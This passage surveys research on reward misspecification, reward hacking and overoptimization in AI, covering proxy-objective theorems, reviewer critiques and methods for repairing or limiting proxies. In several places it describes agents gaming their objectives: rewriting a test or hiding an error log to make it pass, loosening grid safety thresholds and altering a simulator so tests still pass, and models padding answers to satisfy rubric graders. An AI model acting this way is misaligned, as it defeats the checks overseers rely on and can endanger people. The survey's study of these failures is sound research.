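A conference reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper thought that the results depended heavily on the assumptions of strict increase. The reviewer paraphrased Theorem 2 as the near-tautology that going arbitrarily far must do arbitrary damage unless one can go arbitrarily far without such damage. The reviewer recommended using a linear utility and a convex set of possible states, with pictures, and raised the score when the authors agreed to simplify, but the published theorems keep the general form.

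The criticism is fair. Because C increases with every attribute, all attributes compete, and the robot can always reduce an unmentioned attribute to increase a mentioned one. Real goods often compete less. A recommender would have no reason to degrade the community's well-being if doing so freed nothing that could earn revenue, and it would have a reason not to if unhappy users left. The theorems apply where reducing the omitted attribute makes room for more of the mentioned ones, and determining whether it does requires knowledge of the particular case.

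Another reviewer rejected the whole set-up because it assumed an agent that could do arbitrary tasks, which "no systems we have today" could do. The reviewer argued that engineers built AI for specific jobs and tested each objective before use. This objection is much weaker now that developers deploy language models as general-purpose agents that write software and operate other programs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* how this widens the range of available shortcuts. For example, an agent told to make a test pass may rewrite the test or suppress the error log. The reviewer also doubted that a fixed list of numbers, combined into a single score, can represent human preferences. General-purpose agents don't resolve that doubt, but Neth's conditions partly do, since Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states and Minimal Balance needs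 only a set of best ones.

### Proxies that mention everything

Including every attribute in the proxy may not prevent this loss of utility. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study "tradeoff proxies", which increase with every attribute the designer cares about but may trade one for another at the wrong rate. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if optimizing it without limit always brings expected true utility down to η or lower, regardless of the optimizer or its starting point.

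Their Theorem 6.1 applies when the possible attribute values are bounded. Under it, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if the true utility is η or less at some state on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. This is because optimizing any proxy that increases with every attribute leads to the frontier, and for each state on the frontier, optimizing some such proxy leads exactly there.

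In the recommender, the worst point on the frontier is (10, 0, 0, 0), which is all revenue and has a true utility of 10. So some proxy that values all four attributes lowers the platform's true utility from 16 to 10, which is below the 14.1 that resulted from leaving two of them out. Even a proxy that isn't contrived can do worse than omission. For example, 10A + B + C + D only overweights revenue, but it leads to about (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99) and a true utility of 12.8.

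Mentioning every attribute in the proxy gives some protection. The worst state, (0, 0, 0, 0), is not on the frontier, so no tradeoff proxy leads there. Cross and colleagues show that a tradeoff proxy can reach the worst possible state only if the set of possible states has a shape they describe as "not terribly natural".

In another part of the paper, they drop the attributes and suppose that designers can test the proxy directly. The proxy must agree with true utility to within a set tolerance on all but a small fraction of sampled states. However strict the test, some catastrophic proxy passes it. The proof constructs one by adding to true utility, at the worst state, a spike too narrow for the test to detect. As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, such results show that bad proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability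 distribution over proxies, which their model doesn't have.

### How much a safe objective has to convey

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, replace the list of attributes with a measure of information. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, ignoring the actions that led to them. The designer conveys a limited number of bits about her true reward, and a highly capable agent, which knows how its environment works, optimizes the resulting proxy. Their Theorem 1 gives the minimum number of bits needed for the expected true reward to reach a safety threshold V:

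bits ≥ (1/p) · D(V ‖ v).

Here v is roughly the true reward that results from optimizing an arbitrary objective, and D, the relative entropy, measures how hard it is to raise the true reward from v to V. A capable agent that tries to bring about a given outcome has some chance of being able to do so, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is that chance for the most attainable outcome. A small p makes the requirement much larger because the agent probably can't reach any single safe outcome the designer names. The designer in effect needs a list of about 1/p safe outcomes, so that the agent can likely reach at least one.

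Suppose V is 0.5, v is 0.001 and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, and the total is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a small file. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure for a coding agent by assuming that one outcome, a whole future history of logs and requests, takes terabytes to specify, and that the list contains millions or billions of outcomes. But identifying some safe outcome takes that much information only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. The bound holds given its premises, but how much it matters in practice depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

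The first theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about whether another would be. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within clusters of similar outcomes but none between clusters. Human preferences have far more structure than either theorem assumes, and a system that learned this structure would need fewer bits.

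Under these conditions, an agent is dangerous because it is competent, and random or simple behavior is safe. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs the software of an electricity grid, and its proxy rewards fewer outages and more passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would not cause this harm because its code changes would not be accepted.

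This is why limiting capability can help. Marklund and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from a baseline, the best behavior available without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. They prove that, however few bits the designer conveys, some combination of proxy and penalty strength does better than the baseline, provided that the baseline policies sometimes differ in true value. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Under light optimization pressure, the agent only shifts its choices among ordinary behaviors, where even a little information about the designer's wishes is useful. Under heavy pressure, it seeks out extreme outcomes about which the proxy contains no information. In the recommender example, too, stopping at (5, 5, 5, 5) would have been ideal. The theorem guarantees that a good stopping point exists for some proxy, but doesn't specify where it is.

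### Overoptimization measured in language models

Experiments on language models show a similar rise and fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) builds on earlier work in which a model trained against a learned reward first improved, then stalled or got worse as it moved further from its original behavior. The paper uses a large reward model as the true objective and trains smaller ones to imitate it from pairwise comparisons. The achievable gain grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The mechanism differs from the one in the 2020 model. A learned reward estimates overall quality and makes errors because its data are limited, so more data help. In the 2020 model, the proxy A + B measures revenue and engagement perfectly, and no amount of data about them would reveal anything about diversity. A measured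 rise and fall is therefore not in itself evidence for Theorems 1 and 2.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide a closer match in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using another model to grade the answers against a written list of criteria, and separated the grader's mistakes from gaps in the list. Even with a stronger grader that made far fewer mistakes, judges who used the list preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Training mainly improved completeness, which the lists rewarded heavily, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. Longer answers with more claims satisfy more criteria but leave more room for error, so these qualities may compete much as the 2020 model assumes. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence for this explanation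 as correlational.

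## Correcting the objective or limiting its effects

The cautious robot in the 2017 paper could do better by asking its designer what she wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, describes how the robot might choose its questions, and later methods collect other kinds of evidence from people. Because any proxy will be incomplete, the remedies in the 2020 paper instead either restrict what the robot may change or replace the proxy as circumstances change.

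### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

Alice, the designer in the 2018 paper's main example, wants a program that buys flights for her. She likes low prices but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a red-eye, a flight with an overnight leg. Suppose the training set has three flights, with details that fit the paper's prices:

| Price | Stops | Red-eye | Total cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
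| $6 | 1 | Yes | 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 |
| $7 | 0 | Yes | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| $8 | 1 | No | 8 + 5 = 13 |

Alice first writes a reward that counts only the price, and the program picks the $6 flight. She adds a penalty of 5 for each stop, and it picks the $7 flight, which is the best of the three. She stops there, not noticing that she forgot to penalize red-eyes. On the next set of flights, the program buys a cheap red-eye that she would have paid to avoid.

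The original inference can't fill this gap, because Alice's final reward is evidence that the $7 flight is best, which is true whether she hates red-eyes or doesn't mind them. The program needs to know how she ranks the two flights she rejected, and it can find out by limiting her options. It offers her two rewards that ignore stops. One counts only the price and leads to the $6 flight, while the other also penalizes red-eyes by 3 and leads to the $8 flight. Alice wants neither flight, but she prefers the $8 one, so the program learns that avoiding a red-eye is probably worth more than $2 to her.

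These comparisons can reveal much more than a single free choice. A perfectly accurate designer who picks the best of five proxies gives one of only five possible answers, but if she compares them in pairs, the system can learn her full ranking, which is one of 120 possible rankings.

The system chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)].

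H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term favors questions whose answers the system can't predict. The second discounts questions that are unpredictable only because the designer herself would answer almost at random. If two candidate rewards are equally likely and would lead her to opposite, definite answers, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If she would be indifferent under both, it is 1 − 1 = 0.

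Questions with few options also reduce the computation needed for inference, because the normalizing constant covers only the rewards offered instead of every proxy the designer might have written. In a second type of question, she sets the weights of one or a few features, perhaps with sliders, while the system fixes the other weights at informative values.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, the program chose among 100 flights, each with 20 randomly drawn features. In the other, a robot moved around a 10 × 10 grid with walls and 20 objects, some to approach and some to avoid. Each experiment had 20 questions. After each question, they measured regret in environments the system had not seen. Regret is how much less true reward the system earned than the best possible behavior would have.

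The original method, which is in effect one very large question, did better at first. Asking small questions gave better results after as few as five questions, even when the researchers picked them at random, and choosing them for their information gain improved the results further. Questions about simple weighted sums were also enough to infer a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features. But when the researchers wrongly assumed in the inference that the true reward was a weighted sum, the results had little remaining uncertainty and were still poor in the test environments.

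A simulated designer answered all the questions, following the same model and level of skill that the inference assumed. The results therefore show how much the questions help if that model is right, but not whether people would answer this way. The method also wouldn't have solved the lava problem, because Alice judges rewards by the behavior they produce in training, where there is no lava. The researchers suggest that the system might also choose the training environments.

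### A separate reward for each environment

A designer who tunes one reward for many environments often fixes the behavior in one and breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, the designer instead writes a separate reward for each environment. The system combines these rewards into a posterior over the true reward and plans with the average of that posterior. Ellis Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan tested this method on people.

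Thirty online participants used sliders to design rewards for five grid worlds, and 60 did so for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Across the two studies, designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than designing one for all of them. Participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use, and it led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Part of that reduction in regret could have come from the inference rather than from designing the rewards separately, so the researchers also applied the inference to the jointly designed rewards. Separate design still had significantly lower regret.

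The benefit of separate design depends on how well the problem divides. In further grid-world studies, separate design was clearly better when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. The methods performed about equally when each environment contained only two features, because the trade-offs were easy either way, and when each contained all five, because each environment was then as hard as the whole problem. With three, seven or nine environments, separate design did not save a significant amount of time, although regret remained lower.

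The participants had an easier task than Alice in one respect, because the researchers showed them the desired route and asked for a reward that would produce it. The studies therefore measure how well people can turn a known goal into numbers, but not whether they would remember to include everything they care about.

### Repairing a proxy from preferences

Both methods assume that the designer can pick or write rewards that produce roughly the right behavior in training. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from proxies that already lead to very bad behavior. They treat the true reward as the proxy plus a correction. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected proxy and have a person compare its behavior with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.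 They then update the correction.

When a person's preference between two courses of action contradicts the proxy's ranking, the system could raise the score of the one the person prefers or lower the score of the other. The method favors lowering the score, and it discourages any change where the preference matches the ranking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect proxies written by people to be either correct or too optimistic, giving some things too much reward, because most known cases of reward hacking exploit an overrated action.

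Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot can go to one of four places and the reference policy always goes to Y.

| Place | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | −5 |
| X | 6 | 6 |
| Y | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 2 | 2 |

The robot first goes to W. The person prefers Y, so the method lowers the score of W to below 4. After this single comparison, the robot goes to X, the best place. If the method had instead raised the score of Y above 10, the robot would have copied the reference policy and never gone to X.

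The same rule can also stop too early. If Z were really worth 8, the proxy would underrate it. The robot would still go to X after the first correction, the person would prefer X to Y, and the proxy would rank them the same way, so the method would not raise the proxy's value for Z. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a similar failure. One version of their algorithm explores further to avoid it, but they did not use that version in the main experiments because the calculation is intractable in complex settings.

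They tested the method on pandemic policy, glucose control, traffic and a tomato-watering grid, the same settings that Liu and colleagues used. In the traffic task, the proxy rewards the average speed of all vehicles, so the self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramp to keep other cars from merging and slowing the highway. In the glucose task, the proxy puts lowering the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health.

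After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced much better results than any rival method in three of the four settings. In the traffic setting, the method matched the usual approach of learning a reward from preferences alone. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine independent runs per method, their method significantly beat every rival in at least one round in the same three settings. No rival significantly beat it once it had received its first preferences.

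The method needs fewer preference comparisons than competing methods, but still needs many. Each round used 361 comparisons for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the pandemic. The researchers generated all of these from the true reward because paying experts for so many judgments would have been too expensive.

The method gradually relaxes its preference for lowering scores, so it can also correct a proxy that is too pessimistic. When the tomato proxy penalized visits to three of the nine tomatoes, the method still came close to the best result but needed more preferences. It also did well on a pandemic proxy whose penalty for critical cases was 20 times too small. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this proxy pessimistic too, but a smaller penalty never lowers a reward, so the proxy is optimistic by their own definition. The tomato, traffic and glucose results are better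 evidence that the method can work when the proxy is not optimistic. The proxy still has to contain some information, and the method failed to reach a near-optimal result on the tomato grid when the starting reward was random.

A repaired proxy can still be overoptimized. In the glucose task, training a new policy for much longer than during the repair eventually worsened the true results.

### Holding the other attributes fixed

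Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose remedies for a proxy that remains incomplete. They keep the compactness condition that guarantees overoptimization, and also assume that true utility is concave (it has no increasing returns) and that the resource constraint is convex.

The first remedy forbids the robot to change any attribute left out of the proxy. The proxy scores the included attributes exactly as true utility would if the others kept their current values, so every gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true utility (Proposition 2). This result follows almost immediately from the set-up, and a conference reviewer called it more a definition than a theorem.

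The rule prevents harm but may also prevent any benefit. In the recommender that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), keeping diversity (C) and well-being (D) at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units of the resource. The remaining 2 units are only enough to keep revenue (A) and engagement (B) at 1 each. With the proxy A + B, the robot can't improve anything, even though true utility could rise from 16 to 20.

Another reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper objected that keeping things constant is often the wrong goal. If a tree is growing nearby and the proxy omits its height, the robot will have to keep cutting the tree back. The rule makes sense only where the robot is the sole cause of change. The objection is serious because it applies even to a robot that could follow the rule perfectly.

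A natural response is to compare the world with how it would have been without the robot, which allows changes that would have happened anyway, such as a tree growing. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed measuring impact this way in 2017. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite that proposal, but their Proposition 2 covers only attributes that stay at their initial values. They also note that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

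### Changing the proxy along the way

The second remedy lets the designer look at the state of the world at regular intervals and either keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. Overoptimization is then avoidable, since she can stop the robot before it does anything. But the robot might raise revenue by 0.01 while destroying a whole unit of diversity, which raises the proxy and lowers true utility by 0.99. If it can waste resources like this, it can do harm in any interval, however short, and the best guarantee is a gain of zero, from switching it off at once (Proposition 3). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result "unsatisfying and unsurprising".

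They therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an unmentioned attribute only as much as needed to raise the mentioned ones. Under Theorem 3, the designer puts the attributes with the highest sensitivity, or added utility per unit of the resource, in the proxy. Any efficient move that raises this proxy then also raises true utility, as long as it stays close enough to the current state.

In the recommender, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so A + B is the right proxy. Moving a small unit of the resource from diversity to revenue lowers utility by about 0.07 and raises it by about 0.5. If the robot takes equally from diversity and well-being, true utility rises until it reaches 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are 0.1. The designer then has to stop the robot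 or change the proxy, and she should stop it because this is the best possible state.

The guarantee doesn't always last that long. An efficient robot might take everything it needs from diversity and leave well-being alone, reaching about (4.12, 4.12, 4.12, 7), where true utility is 19.4. Revenue, engagement and diversity are then equally sensitive, so no pair of attributes stands out and Theorem 3 no longer applies. True utility has risen by 3.4 but is still below its maximum.

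She also has to check often enough, because Proposition 4 guarantees steady improvement only if the robot moves slowly relative to the time between her decisions. If she looks away at (5, 5, 5, 5) and looks back at (7, 7, 1, 1), true utility has returned to 16 and she has gained nothing. The robot must also not interfere with her ability to change the proxy, which is the problem "The Off-Switch Game" addresses.

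One reviewer compared the procedure to gradient descent, a standard technique that improves a function through many small steps in the best local direction. The comparison makes the result less surprising, but it also shows that the procedure is difficult because someone has to know the direction. The reviewer who raised the growing tree argued that nobody can work out which attributes are most sensitive without knowing the true utility function and the resource constraint. A designer who knew the true utility function could give it to the robot directly.

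That is slightly too strong, since Theorem 3 requires only local knowledge of which attributes matter most now and how utility depends on them near the current state. A platform might know that its users are desperate for more variety without having a formula for everything they value. But people often lack even this knowledge. Alice, for example, forgot red-eyes altogether rather than giving them a low priority. Questions like those in the 2018 method could help a designer compare attributes, but only if those attributes are already on the system's list of features.

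### Combining the two remedies

The two remedies are certain to reach the best state only when combined. At each step, the designer includes the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds the others fixed. In the recommender, she can first trade revenue against diversity, then engagement against well-being.

| Proxy | Held fixed | Resulting state (A, B, C, D) | True utility |
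|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 |
| A + C | B and D | (5, 1, 5, 7) | 18 |
| B + D | A and C | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Proposition 5 shows that this procedure converges to the best possible state in general. True utility never falls, and it stops rising only when every attribute is equally sensitive. Under the assumptions about utility and the constraint, no other possible state is better than the one reached at that point.

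Each proxy in the table contains at most two attributes, but together they cover all four. The model allows this because it limits how many attributes a proxy can mention at once and lets the designer choose any of them, an assumption that doesn't fit its own example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely hard to measure, which is why the platform left it out, yet the second step needs a proxy that includes it. The combined remedy works if the designer lacks space or attention, but not if she has no way to measure the attribute.

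The reviewer who gave the tree example also read the submitted paper as claiming that interaction was necessary, and objected that the results showed only that it was sufficient. The reviewer was right, since Proposition 2 gives a guarantee against harm that requires no interaction. In the published abstract, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call some degree of interactivity "desirable". They also acknowledge that both remedies would be hard to implement, but they offer no way to find the most sensitive attributes without knowing the true utility, and no solution for the growing tree. After reading their rebuttal, the reviewer left the evaluation unchanged and repeated that freezing the unmentioned attributes might be a bad idea even if it were easy.

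The conference accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper anyway. The meta-reviewer judged that the value of formalizing "accepted lore" outweighed doubts about how well the results apply to real systems. Another reviewer, who rejected the paper's general set-up, thought that updating the objective interactively was closer to how engineers build AI systems than writing it only once.
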